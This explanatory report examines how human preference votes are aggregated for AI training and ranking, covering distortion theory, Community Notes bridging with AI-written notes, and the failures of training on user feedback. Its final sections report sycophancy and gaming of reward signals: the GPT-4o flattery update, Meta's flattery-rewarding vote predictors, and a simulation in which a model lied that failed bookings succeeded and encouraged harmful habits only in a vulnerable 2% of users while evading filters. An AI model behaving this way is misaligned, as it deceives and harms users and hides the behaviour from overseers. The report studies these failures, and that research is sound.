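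Some methods do worse than this minimum. Gölz and colleagues prove that a single reward model has a worst-case distortion of at least about β when β is large, which is twice the minimum. They also prove that it never exceeds the square of the minimum. Both bounds assume that training can move the model any distance from its starting point. In practice, developers limit how far it moves, and the worst case then grows exponentially with β. The reward model's scores fit best for replies that appear often in the comparisons, but this limit may leave the model choosing between replies that rarely appeared. DPO has the same distortion in their analysis.

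A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum in all these settings. It looks for a mixture of replies that no other permitted mixture would beat in a vote, so it doesn't need to summarise everyone's preferences as one score per reply.

Arena also fits one Bradley–Terry model to votes from people with very different tasks, so Gölz and colleagues apply their result to its leaderboard. In theory, the top model could be about β times less useful on average than another model on the list. These are worst cases built from carefully chosen populations, not estimates of how wrong Arena or any trained assistant is. Gölz and colleagues also leave open how large the distortion can be when the compared replies come from the model that training starts from, which would be a natural way to collect them.

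The bound on every possible method depends on each person voting only once. With several votes per person, an operator could look for patterns, such as a group that always chooses A. Gölz and colleagues show that the bound would still apply to Borda and Nash learning, because they ignore such patterns.

Another way to do better is to give different people different replies. If half of users value only reply A and half value only reply B, any single policy delivers an average value of 0.5, while a system that can tell the two groups apart can deliver 1. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to possibly overlapping groups that the operator defines beforehand. With enough votes from each group, their method achieves the minimum distortion for every group at once and comes close to a distortion of 1 for a group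 whose members share a favourite reply.

They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Their guarantee is no better than the original one if the system's information about users is unrelated to what those users want. In the college example, the chatbot would need information about which students have low incomes.

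### When finer votes make weighting worthwhile

Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, found that finer rating scales give statistical methods more information to use. Each of the 39 crowdworkers in their study, all in Thailand, used an 11-point scale to answer the same 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they were discussing politics at family gatherings.

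The researchers used up to 18 people's answers to predict how a separate group of 19 had answered. The simple method took the share of people who gave each answer and pulled it towards the usual pattern. The sophisticated method was a neural network that had learned from other questions how each person's answers related to those of the separate group. The question was how many people the network needed to match the simple method:

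| Scale | Simple method | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 18 people | About 17 |
| 5-point | 18 people | About 10 |
| 11-point | 18 people | About 8 |

Kagrecha and colleagues attribute the difference to information that the simple method discards. To estimate how many people would give at least a 4, it checks only whether each person's answer is at least 4. A network can also use how far the answer is above or below 4, which a binary vote doesn't record. For example, if someone is usually harsh, a mildly negative answer from them may mean that most others will be positive.

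The binary and 5-point answers were converted from the 11-point ones, so the experiment doesn't show how people answer when they have only two options. The questions were also about people's own lives rather than AI outputs. The network needs many answers from each person, as the Dawid–Skene model does, so neither method can learn much from a user who presses thumbs-up once a month.

In *Lecture 8* of his online course on training with human feedback, Lambert says that almost all developers turn graded comparisons into binary ones before training, as the early Anthropic project did. He also lists as an open question whether disagreement among raters is noise or information.

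### A test with 1,095 participants

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues tried to answer that question by training models. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, and each person rated five AI replies to prompts involving gender. They rated each reply on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings in total. The replies came from a model without safety training, so that some would be offensive. About three people rated each reply, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases, including differences of a single point.

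Men rated replies as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. The researchers used a form of regression that normally describes odds, so "18% less toxic" probably means 18% lower odds of a higher toxicity rating rather than an 18% lower score.

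They then trained seven language models with DPO on the toxicity ratings, combining the ratings in five ways. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the toxicity of the trained models' replies:

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All individual ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only replies with full agreement | −0.039 |

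Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than using the majority rating. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a meaningful signal. Their table suggests a narrower explanation, that majority voting does worse because it ignores how far the minority's ratings were from the rest. Averaging takes that distance into account, and it did about as well as keeping all the ratings, even though it also reduces them to a single number. If two people rate a reply's toxicity as 2 and one rates it as 5, the majority rating is 2 and the average is 3.

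The poor result for full agreement is easier to explain. Raters agreed completely on only about 15% of replies, so this method discarded most of the data.

In another comparison, training on the five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, three-point ratings by 0.225 and binary ratings by 0.198. The reduction was therefore 22% larger with five-point ratings than with binary ones. But participants never used a binary scale. The researchers created the binary ratings by merging points on the five-point scale and dropping neutral ratings, so part of the gap may come from having fewer ratings.

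Training on one group's ratings had smaller effects. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on White and Black participants' ratings differed by 0.046. In each comparison, the group that had judged the original replies more harshly produced the model with the better score.

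GPT-4o-mini scored the replies, and it agreed with human experts 85% of the time. That is probably good enough to detect large differences in toxicity, but GPT-4o-mini applies a single standard of toxicity in a study about how standards differ. If its standard is closer to women's than to men's, models trained on women's ratings will score better for that reason alone.

A toxicity score also can't show whether a model represents more people. Keeping every rating preserves the views of people who found a reply harmless when others were offended, and a model that reflected those views might score worse. The comparisons of scales and of ways to combine ratings measured only toxicity, so a model could also have improved its score by becoming bland or unhelpful. To find out whether preserving disagreement serves more people, the researchers would need members of each group to rate the trained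 models' replies.

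## What does Community Notes show about ranking AI-written text by agreement across groups?

Community Notes ranks notes by bridging, which rewards approval from people who usually disagree. AI systems now write about half of the notes that X shows to the public, so the programme shows how AI-written text fares when what people see depends on agreement across groups rather than total approval.

### From request to publication

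Users can request a note on a post, and X also counts indirect signs of doubt, such as a reply asking its chatbot Grok whether the post is true. Human contributors may write about any post, but AI writers choose posts from lists that X compiles from these signals. AI writers submit their notes through a public interface.

Contributors rate a note as Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. A program then combines the ratings into a score and gives the note one of three statuses: helpful, not helpful, or needs more ratings. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) reports that 9.4% of notes written from January 2024 to June 2026 had helpful status, while 87.1% still needed more ratings.

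A new AI writer must pass automatic checks on 50 trial notes before raters see its work. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, and at least 98% must pass an abuse filter. A model called ClaimOpinion must also predict that raters will find enough of them helpful. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes these rules. All six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, so their figures are the operator's own. Of the 65 AI accounts that began the trial stage, 32 later published a note for rating.

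### Separating helpfulness from viewpoint

The core of the scoring program is a formula that predicts how rater u will rate note n. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, give it as:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the general tendency of all raters to approve of notes.
- i_u is how lenient this rater is.
- i_n is how helpful the note is, and serves as its score.
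- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two viewpoints match and negative when they clash.

The program infers each rater's viewpoint from the ratings alone. It chooses the values of all these terms that minimise the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large values. The penalty on the viewpoint terms is a fifth as heavy as the one on the others (0.03 against 0.15), so the program tends to explain approval by shared viewpoints where it can and attributes only the remainder to the note. According to Li and Bakker, the rater viewpoints closely match politics, with negative values on the left and positive values on the right.

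Under the basic rule, X publishes a note if i_n is above 0.4 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5. A note also needs about 10 ratings to be classified as helpful and about 5 to be classified as not helpful. X runs several variants of the model for different situations, but the original and three major variants determine the status of 89.4% of notes. The program ignores raters if fewer than two thirds of their ratings match the notes' eventual statuses.

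An invented example shows how a note with more helpful votes can lose. Suppose left-leaning raters all have a viewpoint of −1, right-leaning raters all have a viewpoint of +1, and everyone is equally lenient (i_u = 0). The value of μ, 0.17, is what Truong and colleagues obtained from X's real data.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful votes from the left | 152 of 160 (95%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
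| Helpful votes from the right | 4 of 40 (10%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| All helpful votes | 156 of 200 (78%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| Note viewpoint f_n | −0.425 | 0 |
| Score i_n | 0.355 | 0.53 |
| Result | Stays hidden | X shows it |

For Note A, the formula has to give 0.17 + i_n − f_n = 0.95 for raters on the left and 0.17 + i_n + f_n = 0.10 for raters on the right. Adding the two equations gives a score of i_n = 0.355. In this simple case, which leaves out the penalties, the score is the average of the two camps' approval rates minus 0.17. Each camp counts equally, however many of its members vote, so having four times as many raters on the left as on the right doesn't raise Note A's score.

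The penalties hold back notes with few ratings. They pull every note's score towards zero with the same strength, but each additional rating reduces their effect. If the pull were as strong as four ratings (an invented figure), Note B would score 0.38 with 10 ratings and stay hidden. With 100 ratings and the same approval rate, it would score 0.51 and be published.

The formula has no term for accuracy, so X hides Note A even if it is true and shows Note B even if it repeats a mistake that both camps believe.

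### An AI writer against human writers

Li and Bakker's trial, from November 2025 to January 2026, is the most careful comparison of AI and human notes under this system. Their AI writer used one language model to research each post and another to write the note. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. The researchers compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

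| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Helpful status | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Not helpful status | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| Average score | 0.25 | 0.24 |

R Street Institute's *New R Street Study* reports that AI writers outperform humans, based on 423,915 notes from people and 24 AI accounts, but how far that holds depends on the measure. Among notes rated either helpful or not helpful, 92% of the AI notes and 81% of the human ones were helpful. When undecided notes are included, human notes were rated helpful more often than AI notes, but they were also rated not helpful more often.

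Timing also put the AI notes at a disadvantage. The AI writer could write a note only after enough users had flagged a post, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Later notes get less exposure and fewer ratings, which lowers their scores. When AI and human notes appeared at about the same time, Li and Bakker found no evidence that the AI notes attracted fewer ratings.

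They therefore analysed individual ratings, allowing for differences between raters and between notes. Among raters at the political centre, AI notes scored 0.104 higher on the scale from 0 to 1, where human notes averaged about 0.785. The advantage depended on the rater's viewpoint. Putting different viewpoints into their fitted equation gives:

| Rater's viewpoint | Estimated advantage of AI notes |
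|---|---|
| −0.8 (left) | +0.05 |
| −0.5 | +0.10 |
| 0 | +0.10 |
| +0.5 | +0.01 |
| +0.8 (right) | −0.09 |

Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes received better ratings than human notes across the political spectrum, which is true of the average ratings from their left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning groups. But the advantage on the right was very small, about 0.01 in a version of the analysis that used the three groups. The equation also implies that raters furthest to the right preferred human notes, though this is uncertain because a fitted curve is least reliable at its ends. Still, the AI notes' advantage came mostly from the centre and the left, which is a weaker result than broad agreement.

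In a second analysis, the researchers recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18, a statistically significant difference. The share that reached helpful status was 2.40% for AI notes and 1.89% for human notes, which was not a significant difference. Both shares were low because so few ratings remained.

When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the ratings were equal in 71.0% of cases. The AI note was rated higher in 15.8% and the human note in 13.2%. The researchers couldn't tell which note each person had read first, and someone who has learned the facts from one note may find the next less useful.

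### X's own AI writer

The largest AI writer belongs to X itself. It is called the Community Writer, and Miller and colleagues describe how it works:

1. One model predicts whether a post will ever receive a helpful note, using its text, its author's history and how users have reacted to it. In the longest of X's lists, which has about 24,000 posts a day, only 17% of posts get through.
2. Two versions of Grok research the post and write up to three drafts each. One version had extra training on what people had previously found helpful.
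3. ClaimOpinion picks the best draft from each version, and other models reject drafts that they expect to fail.
4. After submission, a further model checks the incoming ratings every minute and deletes the note if it looks unlikely to become helpful. It can do this after only three ratings.

Between 2 and 29 June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached helpful status. Counting all AI writers, 59% of posts with a helpful note had one written by AI. These are X's figures, but they are close to Indicator's outside count for May. The Community Writer uses several accounts, so some of the eight AI contributors in that count were probably its accounts.

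Speed is one of the Community Writer's main strengths. AI writers with a good record get access to longer lists, where posts appear sooner. The median post was about three hours old in the longest list and ten hours old in the shortest. When the Community Writer and someone else both proposed a note on a post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time, excluding notes it later deleted. AI notes therefore don't have to be late, although lateness held back Li and Bakker's writer.

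Miller and colleagues argue that AI writers add to human work instead of replacing it. Daily helpful notes rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026, and 42% of posts with a helpful note in June had no human proposal. They infer that human contributors saw the AI note, liked it and felt no need to write another. That may often be right, but the 42% figure would look the same if people had stopped writing because an AI writer usually proposed a note first. To distinguish these explanations, we would need to know how many notes people would have written without the AI writers.

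The Community Writer received 22% of all ratings. Of the ratings on its notes, 29% went to notes that became helpful, compared with 17% for the most successful human writers. Part of this gap arises because the program deletes failing notes early, which stops them from collecting more ratings. The comparison is better evidence of how the program manages its notes than of how good they are.

### Drafts that raters help revise

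In February 2026, X added collaborative notes. An experienced contributor flags a post, an AI system writes a draft, and raters can suggest changes as well as rate it. The system then decides whether to write a new version, which raters rate from scratch. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 versions written by 5 May 2026, on 10,600 posts.

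The most common suggestions disputed a claim (40.1%) or gave an opinion on whether the post needed a note (21.4%). Another 4.8% objected to AI writing notes. Almost half of all suggestions contained nothing that others could check. The AI system was most likely to act on criticism of sources (37.7% of the time) and almost never acted on value judgements (1.2%).

Final versions scored significantly higher than first drafts. De and colleagues also report that the best version of each note scored higher than the first, but this is weaker evidence because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. They credit human feedback with the improvement, but the study had no comparison group of drafts that the AI system revised without suggestions, so some of the gain may come from a second attempt or from news that arrived in the meantime.

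Revision produced few published notes. Over the same period, 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes. A shortage of raters explains much of the low rate. The median collaborative note had 5 different raters across all its versions, while AI notes had 12 and human notes had 23. A note needs about 10 ratings to reach helpful status, so a typical collaborative note had little chance of being published, regardless of its quality.

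Only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second. De and colleagues suggest carrying earlier ratings forward, using the people who rated both versions to estimate how everyone else's opinion would have changed. They also point out that 76.5% of the posts had no other note, so even a low success rate adds some coverage. The low rate may also be partly because the posts were harder to write about.

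### Too few raters

The shortage of ratings affects the whole programme. In X's June data, 54% of the notes that still needed more ratings had fewer than 10. The other 46% had no verdict despite having 10 or more, so extra ratings alone would not settle every case.

AI writers can produce notes much faster than volunteers can rate them. To use fewer ratings on notes that will probably fail, X filters posts and drafts beforehand and deletes weak notes early. Miller and colleagues add that contributors find it satisfying when a note they rated is published, which may keep them involved.

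Early deletion gives a lot of power to the first few raters. Their ratings can get a note deleted before it reaches later raters who would have supported it. X limits this risk by requiring more confidence before deleting a note with only three or four ratings, and by giving the deletion model separate counts for raters with positive, neutral and negative viewpoints.

New human authors have also become less likely to keep writing notes. Of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared first-time authors whose notes scored just above and just below the 0.4 threshold for publication, and found no clear effect of publication on whether they continued.

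### Accurate notes that one camp rejects

Requiring agreement makes it hard for one camp to get a note published alone, but much easier for it to block one. In the earlier example, thousands more "helpful" votes from the left could at most raise Note A's approval among left-leaning raters from 95% to 100%. That would raise its score from 0.355 to 0.38, which is still below the threshold. To be published, the note would need approval from more than 19% of right-leaning raters, and it has 10%.

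When the facts favour one party, honest raters can keep an accurate note hidden in this way. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), an essay by an election-integrity researcher who runs an AI writer, gives two cases. In the first, claims spread that officials had rigged the count against a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. California's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement disputed the claims. People and AI writers proposed notes, but none reached helpful status. Later, a false story claimed that the politician James Talarico had been in a mental institution. The most prominent posts drew more than a hundred proposed notes, and about 2% had helpful status when the researcher checked. The researcher's AI-written note had received five ratings.

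The essay also cites a study of 1.9 million notes in 13 countries, which found that the system has trouble with polarising subjects because of its algorithm's design.

The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* reports on a wider count that supports the same conclusion. The October 2026 study by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found no note on 93.1% of the false claims about the US midterm elections that it had identified on X. Only 13 posts carried one. The report doesn't separate posts for which no one proposed a note from those where raters failed to agree, so the missing notes can't all be attributed to bridging.

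The main defence of bridging is that a correction from ordinary users may persuade people who distrust professional fact-checkers. The essay's author accepts this and has supported the programme since 2022. Published notes also seem to reduce sharing, as Miller and colleagues cite research in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Both points concern notes that are published, and neither helps with claims where the two camps disagree about the facts.

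### Organised down-rating and simulated attacks

People can also block a note deliberately. Suppose 60 more right-leaning raters agree to call Note B unhelpful. Approval on the right falls from 70 of 100 to 70 of 160, or 44%. Average approval across the two camps drops to 57%, and the score falls from 0.53 to 0.399, just under the threshold.

Columbia Journalism Review reports that the owner of a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers asked them to rate a note on one of the owner's posts as not helpful. The note had gained helpful status about three hours after the post and lost it after about a day. The timing suggests that the appeal worked, though scores can also fall as ordinary ratings come in. Journalists found at least twenty similar appeals from this channel and another.

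Outsiders can't easily measure how often this succeeds, because they don't know which notes deserved to be published or which raters were honest. Truong and colleagues got around this by running X's published code on artificial ratings. They gave each of 20,000 notes a true helpfulness and a true viewpoint, did the same for 10,750 raters, and matched the number and mix of ratings to X's data. They then measured two kinds of error:

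- The suppression rate is the share of truly helpful notes that the program fails to publish.
- The pollution rate is the share of published notes that are not truly helpful.

| Simulated conditions | Suppression rate | Pollution rate |
|---|---|---|
| Small test in which everyone rates every note | 1.3% | 7.0% |
| Realistic number of ratings, no polarisation | 30–40% | 30–40% |
| Raters differ greatly in leniency | Over 80% | Lower |
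| Notes are highly polarised | Over 40% | Almost 80% |
| About 12% of raters always down-rate helpful notes | 100% | 100% |
| About 20% of raters down-rate only one side's helpful notes | 100% for that side | Close to 100% for that side |

The first two rows suggest that thin data is a large part of the problem. The formula works well when everyone rates everything, and much less well when most people rate few notes. (Another passage in the paper puts suppression above 40% in every realistic condition, so the second row may be slightly too favourable.)

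The collapse at 12% comes from the filter that removes unreliable raters based on how often they match the notes' final statuses. When there are enough dishonest raters, they change those statuses, and the filter stops removing them. In the targeted attack, the other side's notes were unaffected. With polarised raters who mostly rated one side's notes, as few as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the notes they targeted.

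Some of these errors are small. "Helpful" here means a true score of at least 0.4, so a published note with a true score of 0.39 counts as pollution. Without dishonest raters, published notes were on average about 1% less helpful than the notes that should have been published. In that case, the suppressed notes are the greater loss, because readers get nothing in their place.

About 605,000 people write or rate notes in a month, according to Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues, so a 12% attack rate would mean more than 70,000 people acting dishonestly all the time, which seems unlikely. Blocking a single note takes far fewer people, as the example with 60 raters shows. A simulation that spreads dishonest raters evenly over thousands of notes doesn't capture that kind of attack.

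Truong and colleagues suggest detecting a sustained campaign by watching for a drop in the share of one side's notes that X would publish. In the targeted simulation, that share fell from about 20% to 1%. But they warn that the program's own estimates of which side a note is on can be poor, so an operator would need some other way to label notes.

### Writing for the raters' approval

The Community Writer predicts approval at nearly every stage, using models trained on past ratings to choose posts, help write drafts and decide which drafts to submit. X also rewards AI writers for predicting approval well, by letting those with higher hit rates submit more notes. A writer's hit rate is its share of helpful notes minus its share of unhelpful ones. An established writer with a hit rate of 20% may submit 500 notes a day, one with 10% may submit 50, and one with 2% may submit about 6.

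These limits protect raters from poor notes, but they also penalize writing about contested subjects. The election bot was set to write about health as well, to improve its numbers. Its notes on harmless topics, such as the causes of body odour, did well, but notes explaining that studies show COVID vaccines to be safe received a very hostile response.

Li and Bakker's data give some idea of what raters reward. Their writer had no training on ratings, but they refined its instructions over a month to suit the programme, and they used ClaimOpinion as a final check. The table shows how often raters chose some of the optional reasons for their votes on posts with both kinds of note. The first row covers favourable and middling ratings, and the others cover unfavourable and middling ones:

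| Reason | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |

The AI notes did better on sources and tone, but critics called them incorrect about as often as human notes (the small difference was not statistically significant). The AI notes' sources were also somewhat better by outside ratings of news sites, although those ratings covered only 58% of the links in AI notes and 38% of those in human notes. Critics more often found the AI notes unnecessary, typically when the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. This suggests that the AI notes were rated higher for reasons other than having fewer errors, though not that they were misleading.

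People still make the final decision about what appears, as Miller and colleagues reply, since AI changes how notes are written and not how X selects them. But models have already removed the posts and drafts that they predict raters will dislike, so raters choose only from what remains. They may never see an accurate correction that a model predicts one camp will reject.

As another safeguard, X has published the Community Writer's code, so outsiders can examine how it selects notes. Copying the writer may be harder, because it includes a version of Grok trained on Community Notes data, and X forbids developers from using its content to train or fine-tune the most capable kinds of model.

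Miller and colleagues cite a study in which medical professionals checked 205 notes about COVID-19 and found 97% of them accurate. That is strong evidence for those notes, but the study appeared in 2024, before X admitted AI writers, so it can't show how accurate notes are when a program has chosen and written them to win approval.

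## What has happened when models were trained on users' votes?

X's Community Writer learns from past ratings, but people still rate each of its notes before the public sees it. A chat assistant's replies reach users without this check. If a company trains an assistant on users' votes and the votes favour the wrong replies, millions of people can receive similar replies as soon as the new version is released.

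### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

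OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply, and the outcome depends on the weight given to each. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes in ChatGPT, changed the use of memory and included fresher data.

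OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to make the model sycophantic. The company believes that these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

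Changes that look harmless individually can together make training favour flattery. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.20 more than a flattering one, and a new vote signal and some other change each add 0.12 to the flattering reply's score. Either change alone leaves the candid reply ahead by 0.08, but both together put the flattering reply ahead by 0.04, so training starts to favour it.

Measuring how much the votes contributed would require training the same update without the vote signal and comparing the two models, but neither of OpenAI's two posts on the episode reports such a comparison. The earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, comes closer to blaming the votes, because it attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also describes thumbs votes as a normal part of how the company shapes its models, so the April update probably introduced the separate reward signal,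 not the use of votes itself.

Before release, the new version did well on fixed sets of test prompts, but none of those tests tracked sycophancy specifically. OpenAI then ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though their concern was mostly with its tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reaction, and now calls that decision wrong.

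The A/B test was a poor check on the vote signal because it shared the signal's bias. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs votes, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will do well in a test that counts their approval, however many users take part.

OpenAI said it would block future launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good. It promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early. Volunteers may differ from ordinary users, so early trials bring back the problem of self-selection. OpenAI also planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when it used feedback. It did not say it would stop training on votes, which it still considers useful because a thumbs-down usually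 means something went wrong.

### What Meta's vote predictors learned

Meta ran into similar trouble with the AI characters that people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* describes 15 versions of the underlying model, built between January 2024 and April 2025 to increase engagement. The developers measured how many people used the characters and how much those people used them.

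They trained models to predict five reactions to a reply: a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a written comment, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. The predictors for thumbs-up and for continuing looked the most promising. In a small study, they largely agreed with the main reward model, which had learned from trained annotators' choices between replies. But four biases made the predictors too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning:

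| What users did | What the predictor learned |
|---|---|
| Skipped voting on an early clarifying question, then voted on the final answer | To prefer long answers to clarifying questions |
| Voted at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes | To prefer flattery |
| Gave different ratios of positive to negative votes in different tasks | To recognise the task instead of judging the reply |
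| Showed in earlier messages that they were pleased or annoyed | To read the earlier mood instead of judging the latest reply |

Late voting penalises good questions because users vote on the answer that follows them. Suppose a user asks for a restaurant, the assistant asks about the budget, and the user gives a thumbs-up to the restaurant it then suggests. The question helped to earn that vote, but the log records it only for the suggestion. Users also vote when saying goodbye, a pattern that Han and colleagues found in heart reactions and that the developers compare to the sycophancy in ChatGPT.

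Differences in approval rates between tasks can make a predictor look much better at judging replies than it is. Suppose 90% of votes in romantic role-play are positive, but only 20% of votes on generated images are, and each task supplies half of the votes. A predictor that always predicts a thumbs-up for role-play and a thumbs-down for images is right 85% of the time. But it ignores what the replies contain, so it can't help a model choose between two role-play replies. Training on its predictions might also lead the model to steer conversations towards romance, where the predicted approval is higher.

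The fourth bias has a similar effect. If a user has just written "this is great", a thumbs-up is likely whatever the assistant writes next, so the predictor can predict the vote accurately while learning almost nothing about the reply.

The developers present these biases as observations from their work, not results of controlled tests. They also point to the failure of version 12, which reduced use per active user by 2.9% and left the number of users almost unchanged, after the previous version had increased use per active user by 18.2%. Version 12 also used far more emojis than most other versions.

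The developers routinely compare each new version with the old one by counting how often a reward model prefers the new version's reply. For successful versions, this win rate was usually between 50% and 65%. Version 12's win rates had been a warning sign: 70.7% with a reward model for ordinary users' conversations, but only 43.7% with one for internal test conversations. The developers concluded that training had pushed the model towards replies that the first reward model scored too highly. This resembles the overrating of a winner in a noisy vote, except that training keeps pushing the model towards new replies that score too highly.

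*CharacterFlywheel* attributes this failure to overfitting to a reward model and does not describe version 12 as trained directly on votes. The failure therefore shows the danger of optimizing too hard for any imperfect score, but not that votes are worse than annotators' choices.

Because of these problems, the developers use the predictors for thumbs-up and for continuing only to help rank candidate replies. The top reply to each prompt becomes a training example if its score is high enough. This is probably safer than reinforcement learning because the predictors can only choose among replies that existing models write. The developers also limit the win rate of each new version, although the paper gives the limit as 65% in one place and 70% in another.

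Engagement rose again in versions 13 to 15. The developers had also changed their instructions to annotators and their mix of training data, so the restricted use of votes may not fully explain the recovery. Rising engagement doesn't rule out flattery, and the developers don't list sycophancy among their main measures for monitoring replies.

Bias also came from sources other than votes and reward models. In one experiment, the developers removed all emojis from the text that the reward model saw, so it could not reward them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of training. The developers concluded that the model was copying and amplifying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

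Random disagreement, by contrast, did little damage. The developers had three annotators judge each pair of replies and trained one reward model only on pairs where all three agreed. They trained another on every pair, using the choice of one randomly selected annotator for each. On test pairs with full agreement, both models picked the preferred reply about 71% of the time, compared with 67% before this training.

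### When a model treats a few users differently

The updates at OpenAI and Meta changed how a model replied to people in general. A model can also learn to reply differently to different people, which makes harm harder to see in averages across users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this in a simulation.

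The researchers started with a safety-trained version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They used other language models to simulate users and give thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes. They then trained the model on the most positive and most negative conversations using KTO, a method that needs only single votes, and repeated the process with each new version. The conversations covered personal problems, travel and other bookings, advice about risky choices, and politics.

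In the first experiments, bad behaviour could get positive feedback from every simulated user. In the booking conversations, for example, the system returned an error that users couldn't see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the model mentioned the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training in all four settings.

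Real users probably would not all reward such behaviour, so the researchers then divided the users in the conversations about personal problems into two groups. Most gave positive votes to sound advice, but a small group gave them to replies that encouraged a harmful habit. Even when this group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage the habit in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

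One might expect the other 98% to outvote them. An invented example shows why they don't:

| What the model does | Approval from the 98% | Approval from the 2% | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 80% | 40% | 79.2% |
| Encourages everyone's harmful habits | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Encourages only the 2% and advises the rest well | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

The majority's votes would prevent the model from encouraging everyone, but not from encouraging only the 2%, because the majority never sees those replies. An operator who watched overall approval would see it rise by one percentage point. If the operator read 100 random conversations, there would be a 13% chance that none involved the small group.

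Existing tests for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to detect the problem. Williams and colleagues found that the trained model scored no differently on them than the original model did.

The researchers tried two remedies. Adding conventional safety examples had little effect, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Having another language model discard harmful conversations before training often helped, but it backfired in the booking conversations. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned instead to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

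Language models cast the votes, and the researchers decided in advance which behaviour each group would reward. They concede that the conversations about risky choices were unrealistic. The text about each user's background also helped the model tell the groups apart, although the result held when that text did not describe the small group as gullible. The largest model they tested had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The simulation shows what training on votes can produce if a minority rewards harm, but not how large that minority is.

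Paid annotators are less exposed to this kind of targeting because the model usually has no information about them. When users vote on replies, their own messages can reveal a lot about them.

### How real users rated conversations that could mislead them

Later evidence from Claude shows that some real votes do favour worrying responses. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could leave a user with false beliefs, or in which the user hands over moral judgements or important personal decisions to the assistant. In severe cases, for example, Claude confirmed users' theories that they were being persecuted, or wrote messages that users sent to a partner word for word.

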